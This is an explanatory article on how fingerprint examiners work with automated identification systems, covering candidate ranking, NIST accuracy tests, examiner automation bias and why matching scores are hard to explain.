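# Fingerprint examiners and automated matching: deference, unexplained rankings and the risk of a false identification

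## From crime-scene print to computer search: who decides what

Fingerprint examiners compare marks from the ridged skin of the hand to judge whether they come from the same finger. Police have relied on this work for more than a hundred years, and computers have done part of it since the 1980s. An automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS) is software that compares a crime-scene print with those in a database, sometimes covering many millions of people, and returns a short list of the most similar prints. A human examiner then compares the listed prints with the crime-scene print and decides whether one of the listed people left it.

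The examiner formally makes the decision, but the software selects and ranks the candidates the examiner considers. Since about 2010, psychologists and legal scholars have asked how much this influences the examiner's conclusion.

### Prints and conclusions

Friction ridges are the fine raised lines on the skin of the fingers, palms and soles. A finger that touches a surface can leave a trace of them, called a latent print. The Expert Working Group on Human Factors in Latent Print Analysis describes latent prints in *Latent Print Examination and Human Factors* (2012) as unintentional reproductions of the ridge arrangement, formed when substances such as amino acids, proteins and salts pass from skin to surface. Latent prints are often partial, smudged or distorted because people don't press their fingers carefully when they leave them. An exemplar is a print that an official takes from a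 known person under controlled conditions, usually from all ten fingers, and stores for comparison.

Examiners look at the general flow of the ridges and at the minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits in two. *Latent Fingerprint Examination* (Thompson, Black and colleagues, 2017), a review for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, found convincing evidence that ridge patterns vary greatly from person to person, which is why examiners use them. It also found no adequate basis in the scientific literature for assessing how rare any particular feature or set of features is. An examiner who sees twelve minutiae in agreement therefore cannot look up how many other people would show the same twelve.

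A comparison can end in three ways. The examiner can conclude that the latent print and the exemplar came from the same source (an identification) or from different sources (an exclusion), or can report the comparison as inconclusive if the evidence supports neither conclusion. For an identification, *Friction Ridge Analysis and Comparison* (2025), a crime laboratory's written procedure, requires corresponding ridge detail in an arrangement that the examiner would not expect to see again in a print from another source. Aggadi, Coon and Busey (2025), in *Measuring factors associated with identification thresholds in fingerprint analysts*, gave 56 working examiners nearly the same wording, and defined an exclusion as the opinion that the probability of a common source is negligible. These definitions rely on the examiner's expectations and do not require a calculation, which an examiner would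 have trouble supplying given the gap that Thompson and colleagues describe.

No binding American rule sets how much agreement is enough. Some examiners count matching points, but *Fingerprints*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that local practice varies and that there is no established minimum. The current consensus standard, ASB's *Standard for Friction Ridge Examination Conclusions* (2025), defines the categories of conclusion but does not specify how examiners weigh what they see or how a laboratory sets its criteria. Some scales have more than three categories; ASB's 2023 draft of the same standard, for example, included "inconclusive with similarities". According to Aggadi and colleagues, examiners build personal thresholds from training prints of known origin, casework, colleagues who check their work and proficiency tests, and these thresholds can differ widely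 even on the same evidence.

### The four steps of ACE-V

American examiners follow a procedure known by its initials as ACE-V: analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification.

In the analysis step, the examiner studies the latent print alone and decides whether it holds enough detail to be worth comparing. The FBI Laboratory and the contractor Noblis reproduced this step in an experiment, *Measuring What Latent Fingerprint Examiners Consider Sufficient Information for Individualization Determinations*. The test software first showed only the latent print. The examiner marked its features and the clarity of each area, then recorded one of three judgements: of value for individualization (an older word for identification), of value for exclusion only, or of no value. It makes sense to do this before looking at an exemplar, because a faint smudge can pass for a ridge ending once the examiner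 knows that the exemplar has one there.

In the comparison step, the examiner places the two prints side by side and looks for features that correspond in kind and position. The examiner also looks for differences and judges whether each could come from pressure, movement or the surface. In evaluation, the examiner weighs these findings and reaches one of the three conclusions. In verification, a second examiner goes over the prints and, depending on the laboratory, may know what the first examiner decided.

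None of the four steps in ACE-V refers to a computer, and an examiner can apply them to any pair of prints, however the pair was chosen. But how the pair was chosen affects how strong a resemblance is as evidence.

### When the database supplies the suspect

Before computer searching, an examiner usually received a latent print together with the exemplars of someone the police already suspected for other reasons, such as a witness, a motive or stolen property. Searching without a suspect was slow and often hopeless. Clerks filed exemplar cards by the patterns of all ten fingers, so a single partial print gave them little to look up. According to Biometric Update's *NGI delivers faster results from more biometric modalities*, even ordinary requests could take months when the FBI's paper files filled a defunct shopping mall.

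With AFIS, a laboratory can begin with a print instead of a suspect, and the search produces names. In the United States the largest collection belongs to the FBI's Next Generation Identification system (NGI), which serves 114,488 law-enforcement and other customers, according to the Department of Justice's budget request for 2027. Biometric Update's *FBI seeks industry input on biometric algorithms for NGI modernization* summarises a May 2026 FBI notice to software vendors that gives the system's size. The fingerprint gallery holds 200 million records and a separate repository for latent searching holds 650 million, though one person can account for several records. The latent repository receives an average of 24,800 searches a month, or about 298,000 a year. State and local police also run their own systems, so the national number of latent searches is higher.

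The FBI's *Next Generation Identification (NGI) Monthly Fact Sheet* (2015) listed 70.8 million sets of criminal prints and 46.6 million civil ones, with about 8 million people in both files. By September 2023, the criminal file had grown to more than 83 million and the civil file to more than 70 million, according to *Biometric Way Ahead* (Ormerod, 2023), a presentation by an FBI section chief.

The growth matters because a larger database will contain more fingers that resemble a latent print by chance. Suppose that one finger in ten million would look enough like a given latent print to make an examiner hesitate. (The rate is invented; Thompson and colleagues found that nobody knows the real one.) If detectives bring in an innocent suspect, the chance that one of the suspect's ten fingers shows this resemblance is about one in a million. The FBI's earlier database held exemplars from over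 58 million people, or 580 million fingers, according to *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*. In a database of that size, one would expect about 58 such fingers, all belonging to people who had nothing to do with the crime. The software looks for the most similar prints, so it will tend to show the examiner theirs.

A resemblance that would be very strong evidence against a suspect found by detectives is thus much weaker evidence against someone whom the search selected for resembling the print. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, argue that examiners therefore need a new threshold for "sufficient similarity" when a candidate comes from a large database, and that they have to find it by intuition. Dror and Wertheim suspect that practice has not changed enough to keep up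 with the technology. They point to the FBI's 2004 misidentification of Brandon Mayfield in the Madrid train bombings, which rested on a remarkable likeness that the bureau could only have found by searching tens of millions of prints.

### One print through the laboratory

An examiner or technician photographs a partial print, such as one on the frame of a forced window, and improves the image. *Integrating AI Systems in Criminal Justice* (2025), whose author is a certified latent print examiner, describes a typical sequence of capturing the print digitally at 1,000 dots per inch, then adjusting contrast and reducing noise. The examiner carries out the analysis step and decides whether the print is worth searching.

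Next, the software can extract the print's minutiae, or the examiner can mark some or all of them by hand. The software then compares them with the records in its database and gives each likely record a similarity score. This score rises with the resemblance but is not a probability that the two prints share a source. The records with the highest scores form the candidate list, which starts with the top candidate at rank 1 and ends at a cut-off. Dror and Wertheim used lists of ten and twenty in their experiments.

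The examiner opens the candidates next to the latent print and compares them. Dror and Wertheim note that most searches in real casework end without a match. The laboratory can then keep the latent print in a file of unsolved prints, where it can be compared with new exemplars as they arrive. According to the May 2026 notice, the FBI's Unsolved Latent File held 2 million records and was searched 5.2 million times a month, the same number as the main fingerprint gallery. This suggests that newly submitted exemplars are searched against both. A burglar's print can therefore lead to a name years later, when police arrest the burglar for something else.

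If the examiner makes an identification, a colleague verifies it, and the examiner writes a report for the investigators and perhaps a court.

The software extracts features, searches, scores and ranks. The examiner judges the value of the latent print, compares it with the candidates, reaches the conclusion and signs the report. Dror and Wertheim quote a saying among practitioners: "Latent examiners make idents, not AFIS". The saying is correct about who makes identifications, but it leaves out the records that never reach the list. If the software lists twenty candidates, it excludes every other record in the database, and no one looks at those. If the person who left the print is among them, even the most careful examiner cannot correct the omission from the list alone.

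### Time-saver, partner or judge

The cognitive scientist Itiel Dror and the legal scholar Jennifer Mnookin proposed a way to classify such arrangements in *The Use of Technology in Human Expert Domains* (2010), which Dror and Wertheim summarise as three modes. In the first, technology only saves time and effort on something the expert could do anyway, as a calculator does. In the second, expert and technology each contribute something the other cannot, as when a doctor bases a diagnosis on an x-ray. In the third, the technology mainly determines the outcome and the expert has a secondary role, as with a breath test for alcohol, where the instrument produces the result with hardly any human intervention.

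Latent print searching is the task best suited to a partnership between examiner and software. The software makes it possible to search 200 million records, which no examiner could read through. Under present rules, it produces a list of possible matches, and only an examiner can make an identification.

Other fingerprint work relies on software to different degrees. If detectives handed over the exemplars of forty employees and a program sorted them, the program would save time, but the examiner could have managed without it. Routine identity checks rely on software the most. An officer or employer submits clean prints from a known person, and the system looks for that person's existing record. Examiners physically handle less than 3 percent of the FBI's fingerprint transactions, according to Biometric Update's *FBI biometric fingerprint lab gets a party on its 100th birthday*. The Department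 of Justice reports 99.99 percent accuracy for ten-finger checks by algorithm and human examiners together. That figure does not apply to latent prints, which contain far less information.

The label "partnership" also describes a division of duties, which people do not always keep to. An examiner who treats rank 1 as nearly an answer, and glances at the ridges to confirm it, has moved towards the breath-test arrangement even though the written procedure has not changed. Better software makes this more tempting. Tom, Knorr and Davis (2022) report in *Next Generation Identification system* that a more accurate matching algorithm has reduced the number of candidates that examiners at the FBI Laboratory compare per search. The reduction is sensible, but it also means that the software now rules out people whom an examiner would once have ruled out by eye.

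### False identifications, false exclusions and automation bias

A pair of prints is mated if both come from the same finger and nonmated if they come from different fingers. A false identification is an examiner's conclusion that a nonmated pair came from the same finger. A false exclusion is a conclusion that a mated pair came from different fingers. Researchers normally count inconclusive answers separately from both, as in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025), a test that used candidates from NGI.

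A false identification harms the innocent person it connects to a crime. After a database search, that person may have no other link to the case and no idea why the police have come. It also harms the victim, because the police may stop looking for the person who left the print. A false exclusion mostly harms victims and the public, since it clears the true source, but it can also harm an innocent defendant who needs the laboratory to connect the print to somebody else.

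Automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output in place of one's own examination of the evidence, can lead to either error. An examiner who judges by the ranking instead of the ridges may find a wrong candidate more convincing because it came first, or dismiss the right one after a brief look because it came ninth. Using the candidate list to decide where to look is not automation bias, because that is the list's purpose.

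Such a bias does not always change the outcome. In Dror and Wertheim's account, evidence accumulates towards a decision threshold, and a bias adds a push in one direction. The push makes no difference if the ridge detail is already far past the threshold or far short of it. It matters when the evidence is close to the threshold, as it tends to be when an examiner compares a poor latent print with a good look-alike. Deference is also hard to detect in casework because, when rank 1 really is the source, an examiner who barely looked will file the same report as one who checked every ridge.

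## Running the search: how the software ranks candidates and how often it is right

An examiner who pays more attention to rank 1 than to rank 9 relies on the software to sort the candidates well. Whether that is reasonable depends on how the software builds the list and how often it ranks the right person first. On the best-known set of test prints, where the right person is always in the database, the leading program now ranks that person first in more than 99 percent of searches.

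### From image to candidate list

*Latent Fingerprint Recognition* (Grosz and Jain, 2023) describes a complete search system, LFR-Net, in enough detail to follow one print through a whole search. Police products differ in their details from this university system, but it contains the main steps of a modern search.

The first step is enhancement. A neural network (a program that learns from examples by adjusting many numerical weights) removes noise from the image, strengthens the contrast between ridges and background, and fills in covered stretches of ridge. Grosz and Jain had no latent prints to train it on, so they blurred clean exemplars, added noise, blotted out parts, and trained the network to restore the originals. *A Universal Latent Fingerprint Enhancer Using Transformers* (2023) reports that enhancement raised one matcher's rank-1 hit rate on a public set of latent prints from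 62 to 75 percent. But Grosz and Jain warn that some enhancement networks add false ridge lines, and with them false minutiae.

Next, the software removes the background and extracts features. One network finds the minutiae and records the position and direction of each. Another turns the small square of image around each minutia into a descriptor, a list of 96 numbers that is similar for minutiae with similar surroundings. With two coordinates and an angle, each minutia takes up 99 numbers. On a noisy print, many of the minutiae that software finds are false, and on a very poor one it may find none. LFR-Net therefore also lays a regular grid over the print and describes the ridges around every grid point in the same way. A further network describes the whole print in two lists of 384 numbers.

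Together, these numbers form the template, which the software compares instead of the image. It also needs a template for every exemplar in the database.

Detailed comparison is slow, so LFR-Net narrows the field in three stages. It first compares the latent print with every record, using the minutiae and the whole-print numbers, and keeps the best 1,000. It then adds the grid points and keeps the best 500. Finally, it lines up the latent print with each of the 500, recalculates the whole-print numbers from the aligned images, and ranks the candidates. A record eliminated at the first stage is not considered again, even if it would have scored well in the finer comparison.

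The final score is a weighted sum:

score = 0.40 × M + 0.40 × G + 0.18 × V + 0.02 × A

M is the similarity of the minutiae, G the similarity of the whole-print numbers, V the similarity of the grid points, and A the similarity of the whole-print numbers after alignment. Grosz and Jain chose the weights by trying them on a separate set of latent prints. No term measures how common the matching features are in the general population, which is one reason a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90 percent chance that the two prints share a source.

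### Minutiae and learned representations

LFR-Net combines two ways of comparing prints. In the older one, minutiae matching, the software pairs minutiae that have similar descriptors, discards the pairs that don't fit with the rest, and adds up the similarity of those that remain. This is roughly what an examiner does. The number of minutiae varies from print to print.

The whole-print numbers are a learned representation, or embedding, which is a fixed-length list that a network calculates from the entire image. Oblak, Haraksim and Peer (2026), in *AFID*, trained such a network on about 68,000 real images of 12,520 fingers, along with synthetic images. Training rewards the network for producing similar lists for images of the same finger and different lists for images of different fingers. Nobody specifies which features the network should use for this task. The network reduces each image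 to 768 numbers, and comparing two prints then takes a single distance calculation.

That makes embeddings much faster. In Grosz and Jain's timings, a comparison took 0.002 milliseconds with an embedding alone and 0.068 milliseconds with all of LFR-Net. But the embedding alone was less accurate on latent prints. Grosz and Jain searched 258 casework prints from a public collection known as SD 27 against 100,000 exemplars. The embedding alone put the true source at rank 1 for 40 percent of the prints, and the full system did so for 84 percent.

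Part of the trouble is that many embedding systems first turn the print upright, which works for a complete fingerprint but is hard to do with a fragment that shows neither the centre of the pattern nor the general flow of the ridges. Oblak and colleagues trained their network on randomly rotated prints. On a collection with many partial and rotated prints, the network had a rank-1 hit rate of 55 percent, compared with 27 percent for an earlier embedding system and 48 percent for a commercial matcher. On SD 27 its rate was 68 percent, although the search was easier than Grosz and Jain's because only 10,000 other prints were added to the database. Oblak and colleagues acknowledge that minutiae-based systems remain the most accurate on difficult latent prints.

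The two approaches now also overlap, because minutiae matching relies heavily on neural networks. *LEADER* (2026), for example, describes a single network that takes a raw image and outputs the location, direction, type and quality of each minutia. A current "minutiae-based" search may therefore depend on trained networks at nearly every step.

### Reviewing by rank or by score

A laboratory can review a fixed number of candidates from the top of the sorted list, whatever their scores, or it can set a threshold and review only candidates whose scores reach it. With a threshold, some searches leave the examiner with no candidates to review.

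Reviewing by rank makes sense when an examiner has one important print and time to compare twenty candidates, but it does not work for very large numbers of searches. If each of the 5.2 million monthly searches of the FBI's unsolved prints produced twenty candidates, examiners would have to make 104 million comparisons every month.

Three rates describe how well a search performs. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, explains them in *idemia+0008* (2026), a one-page summary of one vendor's results.

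- The hit rate is the share of searches in which the true source appears at or above a given rank, when that source is in the database.
- The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of those same searches that miss the true source, so it equals 1 minus the hit rate. With a threshold, a true source that scores too low also counts as a miss.
- The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches in which a wrong person reaches the threshold, when the true source is not in the database.

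Suppose a laboratory runs twenty searches (the scores here are invented for illustration). In ten of them the true source is in the database and scores 95, 90, 84, 77, 71, 66, 58, 52, 41 and 30. The true source ranks first in the first nine searches, but in the tenth a stranger scores higher. In the other ten searches the true source is not in the database, and the highest-scoring stranger gets 62, 55, 48, 44, 40, 37, 35, 31, 28 and 22.

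| What the examiner reviews | True sources found | FNIR | Strangers put forward when the source is absent | FPIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1, whatever its score | 9 of 10 | 10% | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| Scores of 35 or more | 9 of 10 | 10% | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| Scores of 50 or more | 8 of 10 | 20% | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| Scores of 65 or more | 6 of 10 | 40% | 0 of 10 | 0% |

Raising the threshold from 50 to 65 excludes two strangers but also two true sources. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error, because the highest-scoring stranger, at 62, outscores four of the true sources.

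The same thing happens with real prints. Grosz and Jain repeated their SD 27 search after leaving out the true sources for half of the prints. With a threshold that a stranger's score passed in 2 percent of searches, LFR-Net missed half of the remaining true sources. Earlier, when they had checked only whether the true source ranked first, it had missed 16 percent. The software had often ranked the right person first, but with a score that a stranger could also reach in another search.

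NIST prefers to report FNIR and FPIR together because a hit rate counts a top candidate with a weak score the same as one with a strong score, and examiners spend time comparing the weak candidates.

### NIST's test of search software

NIST first tested latent search software between 2006 and 2012, and later relaunched the test as the Evaluation of Latent Friction Ridge Technology (ELFT). Vendors submit their programs, and NIST runs them on its own computers with prints it does not share with the vendors. The program compares each latent print with the prints of its true source and about 1.6 million other people, most of whom have twenty finger impressions on file. It must return 100 candidates.

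The figure that vendors quote most comes from 285 latent prints that the FBI supplied, all from one type of crime. In July 2026 the highest rank-1 hit rate among 22 programs was 99.3 percent, achieved by a program from the vendor Innovatrics. NIST's *ELFT Report Card innovatrics+0014* (2026) shows that the program failed to put the true source first for two of the 285 prints. It used only the images, and adding the features that examiners had marked did not change this result. With a threshold set to give an FPIR of 10 percent, the best hit rate was 98.9 percent.

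NIST also runs tests on other sets of prints, and the results vary a great deal between sets. The table compares the Innovatrics program with a much faster one from the French company IDEMIA. The IDEMIA results come from NIST's *ELFT Report Card idemia+0008* (2026).

| Latent prints searched | Number | Innovatrics, rank 1 | Innovatrics, threshold at 10% FPIR | IDEMIA, rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
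| FBI solved cases, the 285 in NIST's summary | 285 | 99.3% | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| FBI solved cases, all | 516 | 98.3% | 97.9% | 95.9% |
| FBI Laboratory | 49 | 89.8% | 95.9% | 93.9% |
| Defense Department | 5,257 | 97.0% | 96.0% | 95.3% |
| Fingerprint capture challenge | 2,272 | 74.9% | 71.3% | 71.8% |

(The threshold column credits a true source at any of the 100 ranks, which is why it can exceed the rank-1 column.)

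The 285 prints are the part of the FBI's solved-case set for which examiners had marked features. At rank 1, Innovatrics missed two of these prints and nine of the full 516. It therefore missed seven of the other 231, or 3 percent, so the headline figure comes from the easier part of the set.

The last row, for prints NIST added in March 2026, shows a far larger drop. ELFT (2026) describes them as more than 2,000 latent prints, never released to the public, from a fingerprint capture challenge run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Certified examiners had judged them good enough to use, but the program that did best on the FBI prints failed to rank the right person first for one in four of the IARPA prints.

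A longer candidate list would have helped little. Innovatrics failed to rank the true source first for about 570 of the challenge prints. It listed that person between ranks 2 and 100 for about 81 of these, and did not list them for the other 489. Results for the Defense Department prints were similar: the true source was not ranked first for about 158 prints and was missing from the top 100 for about 117.

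The Defense Department set is the best for measuring progress because it is large and NIST has used it for several years. Fiumara (2025), in *Friction Ridge Technology Evaluations at NIST*, compared each vendor's first program with its latest as of April 2025.

| Vendor | Rank-1 hit rate, first | Rank-1 hit rate, April 2025 | FNIR at 1% FPIR, first | FNIR at 1% FPIR, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
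| IDEMIA | 89.6% | 96.2% | 17.5% | 6.2% |
| Innovatrics | 90.9% | 95.5% | 25.8% | 8.0% |
| Neurotechnology | 80.5% | 94.9% | 40.8% | 9.4% |
| NEC | 58.9% | 90.4% | 62.4% | 16.9% |
| Beijing Hisign Technology | 92.6% | 95.1% | 17.9% | 52.7% |

By July 2026, Innovatrics had reached a rank-1 hit rate of 97.0 percent on these prints and had cut its misses at 1 percent FPIR to 4.9 percent. Most vendors' gains since their first programs are much larger when measured with a threshold. The programs have become better at sorting the list and also at giving the true source a score that other people's prints seldom reach.

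Hisign's results showed the opposite pattern. Its newer program ranked the true source first more often than its older one did, but with a strict threshold it missed more than half of the true sources. Upgrading would have helped a laboratory that reviewed candidates by rank, but one that relied on a strict threshold would have lost about 42 percent of the true sources it used to find.

The programs differ even more in speed than in accuracy. On a single processor core, the leading Innovatrics program took over three hours for an average search, and the NEC program in NIST's *ELFT Report Card nec+0016* (2026) took about two and a half. IDEMIA's took two minutes. IDEMIA's latest program in April 2025 needed about 48 minutes, so its 2026 entry was about 24 times faster but slightly less accurate on the Defense Department prints. A police system can divide a search among many processors, but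 a buyer still has to choose between faster searches and a few more hits.

NIST is moving its fingerprint tests to a common name, Friction Ridge Image and Features Technology Evaluations (FRIF TE). According to NIST's *Friction Ridge Image and Features Technology Evaluations* (2024), the latent search test will become "Mark One-to-Many" (M1N). The July 2026 results still used the name ELFT.

### What a hit rate leaves out

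The prints in the main FBI set come from solved cases, and FBI examiners had confirmed the source of each one. The set therefore excludes prints so poor that nobody ever matched them to a finger. If earlier search software helped to solve the cases, the set also favours prints that software handles well. The prints from the capture challenge are less affected by this problem because they came from known participants. But they are not a sample of casework either, so a working laboratory's hit rate could differ considerably from both figures.

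The set is also small. Biometric Update's *Innovatrics, ROC improve rankings in NIST ELFT, rising to 2 and 3* reported a rank-1 hit rate of 98.6 percent for Innovatrics in February 2026, or four misses in 285. By July the rate had risen to 99.3 percent, a difference of two prints. With two misses in 285, the 95 percent confidence interval for the long-run miss rate is about 0.1 to 2.5 percent. The uncertainty is probably greater, because the full set of 516 prints has only 173 corresponding exemplar images and many of the prints must come from the same people.

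A larger gap comes from the definition of a hit rate, which counts only searches whose true source is in the database. A police laboratory does not know which searches those are, and the software puts someone at rank 1 whether or not the true source is there. Suppose that a laboratory runs 1,000 searches and the true source is in the database for 200 of them. This share is invented, and the real one will vary with the crime and the database. With a hit rate of 99.3 percent, rank 1 is the right person in about 199 searches. In the other 801 or so, about four out of five, rank 1 is someone who did not leave the print, even though the software almost always ranked the true source first when it was in the database.

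With a threshold that gives an FPIR of 10 percent and a hit rate of 98.9 percent, the same laboratory would find about 198 of the 200 true sources, and a stranger would reach the threshold in only about 80 of the 800 searches without a true source. Together, that makes 278 searches, and 29 percent of them would still have no right answer. So even a candidate with a high score needs a full comparison.

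Database size also affects accuracy. When Grosz and Jain enlarged their database from 50,000 to 250,000 prints, LFR-Net's rank-1 hit rate on SD 27 fell from 85.7 to 82.2 percent. The fall slowed as the database grew, which is reassuring, but NIST's fingerprint gallery covers 1.6 million people, still far fewer than the FBI's.

The effect on false positives could be more severe. If each of N people has the same small, independent chance p of reaching the threshold, then

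FPIR = 1 − (1 − p)^N

A threshold that gives an FPIR of 10 percent among 1.6 million people would give about 65 percent among 16 million, since 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65. Real fingerprints will not follow the formula exactly, but a laboratory with a large database cannot simply adopt a threshold from NIST's test. If it sets a higher one, it will miss more true sources.

Finally, ELFT tests only the algorithms at the core of an AFIS, "not the system itself", according to NIST's *Evaluation of Latent Friction Ridge Technology* (2020). An installed system may run an older version of the algorithm, search a database with worse exemplars, or return a shorter list than the 100 candidates in NIST's test. NIST also cannot verify that a program it tested is the product the vendor sells under that name. To learn its own hit rate, a police force would have to run prints of known origin through its own system,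 including some whose source is not in the database if it also wants to know its false positive rate.

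## Why an examiner cannot explain the ranking

A fingerprint examiner can point to the ridge details that two prints share, but usually cannot say why the software ranked one candidate first and another ninth. The examiner may not know which features produced the score, how the software weighted them, how strong the score is as evidence, or why another system would rank the same people differently. These gaps have different causes, so resolving one may not resolve the others.

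### What is missing, and why

Learned features make it hard to say what produced a score. Older matchers compare minutiae, which are features that people defined and an examiner can find on the print. Oblak and colleagues argue that such features limit a system to a part of the print's information that somebody chose in advance. *Minutiae-Anchored Local Dense Representation for Fingerprint Matching* (2025) adds that hand-designed descriptions often fail on latent prints, where quality is low and distortion is common. Networks that learn their own features do better, but the features have no names. AFID, the system that Oblak and colleagues built, has about 28 million adjustable values, and nobody decides what any of the 768 numbers in its embedding stands for. The fingerprint researcher Davide Maltoni writes in lecture slides that classical methods are explainable but deep learning is more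 reliable on poor prints.

The weighting is usually a trade secret. Grosz and Jain published the four weights in their formula, but a police force that buys a commercial system does not get its formula. NIST's *Evaluation of Latent Friction Ridge Technology (ELFT)* (2026), the report card for the program that IDEMIA submitted in May, lists the names and sizes of about 50 files, totalling 2 gigabytes, but not what each contributes to a score. Haber (2018), in *Digital Forensic Comparison of Fingerprints*, objected that because search systems are proprietary, nobody knows how accurately they find the right person. NIST's tests have since gone a long way towards measuring accuracy, but they do not examine how each program calculates its scores.

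Access to a matcher's internal workings does not always let an examiner explain its ranking. Oblak and colleagues released AFID's code and trained network, so anyone can read all 28 million values, but these do not provide a reason that an examiner could repeat. The vendor of an old minutiae matcher, by contrast, may be able to explain every ranking in full but choose not to.

The strength of the evidence is unclear because the scores are uncalibrated, meaning nobody has linked them to how often each score occurs in mated and nonmated pairs. On IDEMIA's scale, for example, the highest-scoring stranger reached 2,063 in 10 percent of searches with the FBI's solved-case prints and 2,204 in 1 percent. An examiner who saw only "2,204" on the screen could not work out how rarely a stranger scores that high. The rate also varies with the set of prints, and with the Defense Department's, strangers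 reached 2,204 in more than 2 percent of searches. The same problem arises in other forensic fields, such as attributing texts. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) notes that the similarity scores of leading neural networks for this task are suitable only for comparison until a separate step calibrates them.

Rankings differ between systems because the software and the databases differ. According to Biometric Update's *ELFT shows improvements in latent fingerprint biometrics accuracy*, a program from the American vendor ROC failed to put the true source in the top five for 0.35 percent of the prints that had examiners' marks. That rate fits one miss in 285, so it apparently comes from the same solved FBI cases on which IDEMIA's program missed ten. If so, ROC's program put the true source in its top five for at least nine prints where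 IDEMIA's did not put it in the top hundred. Neither vendor's customers could explain the difference. The same software will also produce different lists from a state database and a national one, because the true source is ranked against different people.

The ranking also depends on which features the examiner marks. Haber points out that examiners mark different features on the same print and so get different candidates back. When no candidate scores well, some examiners mark the print again and resubmit it. Haber warns that a high score may then rest on less likely features.

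### Examiners' marks against the whole image

If a search depended mainly on the features that examiners mark, an examiner could at least list what went into it. To test whether it does, NIST ran 48 latent prints from the FBI Laboratory through IDEMIA's program three times, using only the features that FBI examiners had marked, then only the image, then both. The marks could include the pattern type and the positions of minutiae. NIST did the same with 285 prints from solved FBI cases, where the marks could also include the core and the delta, two landmarks of the overall pattern.

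| What the program received | 48 FBI Laboratory prints: missed at rank 1 | Missing from top 100 | 285 solved-case prints: missed at rank 1 | Missing from top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked features only | 37.5% | 20.8% | 23.5% | 11.6% |
| Image only | 6.25% | 2.1% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| Image and marked features | 6.25% | 2.1% | 3.9% | 3.5% |

The FBI Laboratory set contains one more print, which has no marks. Using the image alone, the program failed to rank the correct match first for 6.1 percent of all 49 prints, and adding the marks did not change that rate.

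The program evidently got useful information from the image that the marks did not contain, so an examiner who lists the marked minutiae has probably not explained the ranking. The extra information could be the flow of the ridges between minutiae, or ordinary minutiae that the examiner left out or placed less precisely. IDEMIA may also have designed the program for images, in which case it would handle marks alone poorly however good they were. The result does not show that the software finds things examiners cannot see, since examiners also look at the whole image and the marks are only what they wrote down.

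Adding the marks changed the program's scores but hardly affected the outcome, so equal miss rates do not prove that the program ignored the marks. On the full set of 516 solved-case prints, the score that strangers reached in 1 percent of searches rose from 2,204 to 2,226 when the marks were added, and the program missed one more true source at that threshold.

With 48 prints, each print changes the miss rate by about two percentage points. Three misses in 48 are compatible with a long-run miss rate of about 1 to 17 percent, and the prints had only 38 corresponding exemplar images, so some prints must share a source. The difference between 18 misses and 3 is too large to be due to chance, and the results from the 285 prints confirm it. But the small set cannot show whether marks would prevent a miss on one difficult print in fifty, which is where a laboratory would most want them. NIST also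 notes that examiners made the marks "possibly with algorithm assistance", so this was not a clean comparison between human and machine. An average over many searches also cannot show why a particular person was placed at rank 1.

### Minutia pairings and heat maps

Developers have tried to add explanations to the scores that matching software produces. A good test of an explanation is to remove the feature it highlights and see whether the score changes. If the score stays the same, the explanation may look plausible, but it doesn't show how the software produced the score.

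Lines between paired minutiae are the most familiar kind of explanation, and they look like an examiner's own chart. In a pure minutiae matcher, they would show how the score was calculated, because the software adds up the similarity of those pairs. In a mixed system, they show only part of the calculation. Minutiae carry 40 percent of the weight in Grosz and Jain's formula, so a candidate could rank first because of the other 60 percent while the screen displayed a dozen lines. An embedding contains no pairs, so software that drew them for an embedding match would have to calculate them separately, after the score.

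Other recent fingerprint papers examine what networks have learned. Oblak and colleagues attached small decoders to AFID's finished network and recovered minutiae, ridge direction and the outline of the print. This shows that the network retains the information, but not that the matching score depends on it. *LEADER* reports that a network trained to find minutiae learned to encode ridge direction without being explicitly trained to do so, which helps to explain how the software extracts features but not how it scores a match. *Bi-Encoder Contrastive Learning for Fingerprint and Iris Biometrics* (2025) altered random noise to excite chosen layers of a fingerprint network. The images for the deeper layers contained swirls, ridges and forks, and the paper concludes that the network "appears to focus on minutiae-like patterns". Because these images describe the network in general, they would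 look the same whichever candidate came first.

*Topological summaries of fingerprint ridge patterns carry identity information* (2026) describes the shape of the ridge pattern with mathematics whose properties researchers can derive on paper, so someone could trace how a given print led to a given number. That would explain the rankings of a system built this way, but not those of the systems police now use.

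Heat maps colour the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network. In the thought experiment in *Integrating AI Systems in Criminal Justice*, an examiner uses them to check which ridges drove a program's predictions about the person who left a print. This would work only if the maps were accurate, and attractive maps can be wrong. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compared two common methods of making heat maps, using photographs of hands. Grad-CAM++ produced neat, compact patches on the fingers, while Grad-CAM coloured the whole hand and some of the background. When the researchers kept only the highlighted area, the network's confidence fell by an average of 97 percent with the neat maps and 54 percent with the broad ones. The broad maps had an advantage in this test because they kept more of the image, but they also did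 better when the researchers deleted pixels in order of their supposed importance. An examiner would probably have trusted the neat maps more, even though they were less accurate.

The same kind of test works on a similarity score between two images. *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (2025) hides the highlighted parts of a face step by step and measures how far the score falls, then reveals them and measures how far it rises. Hiding the nose and eyes sharply lowered the scores of pairs that showed different people. A laboratory could do something similar by covering a patch of the latent print and checking whether the rank 1 candidate stays first. This would give evidence about what causes the ranking, with the complication that a print with a blank square is unlike any image in the network's training data.

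Some networks do not even need masking. *Transparency Techniques for Neural Networks trained on Writer Identification and Writer Verification* (2025) describes a design whose score is, by simple algebra, a sum of contributions from every pair of regions, one in each image. A map of these contributions therefore shows how much each pair added to the score. But the algebra only works if the network takes a plain average over the image, and AFID combines its features in a more complicated way. The map also doesn't show what it was about the ridges in two regions that made them contribute heavily.

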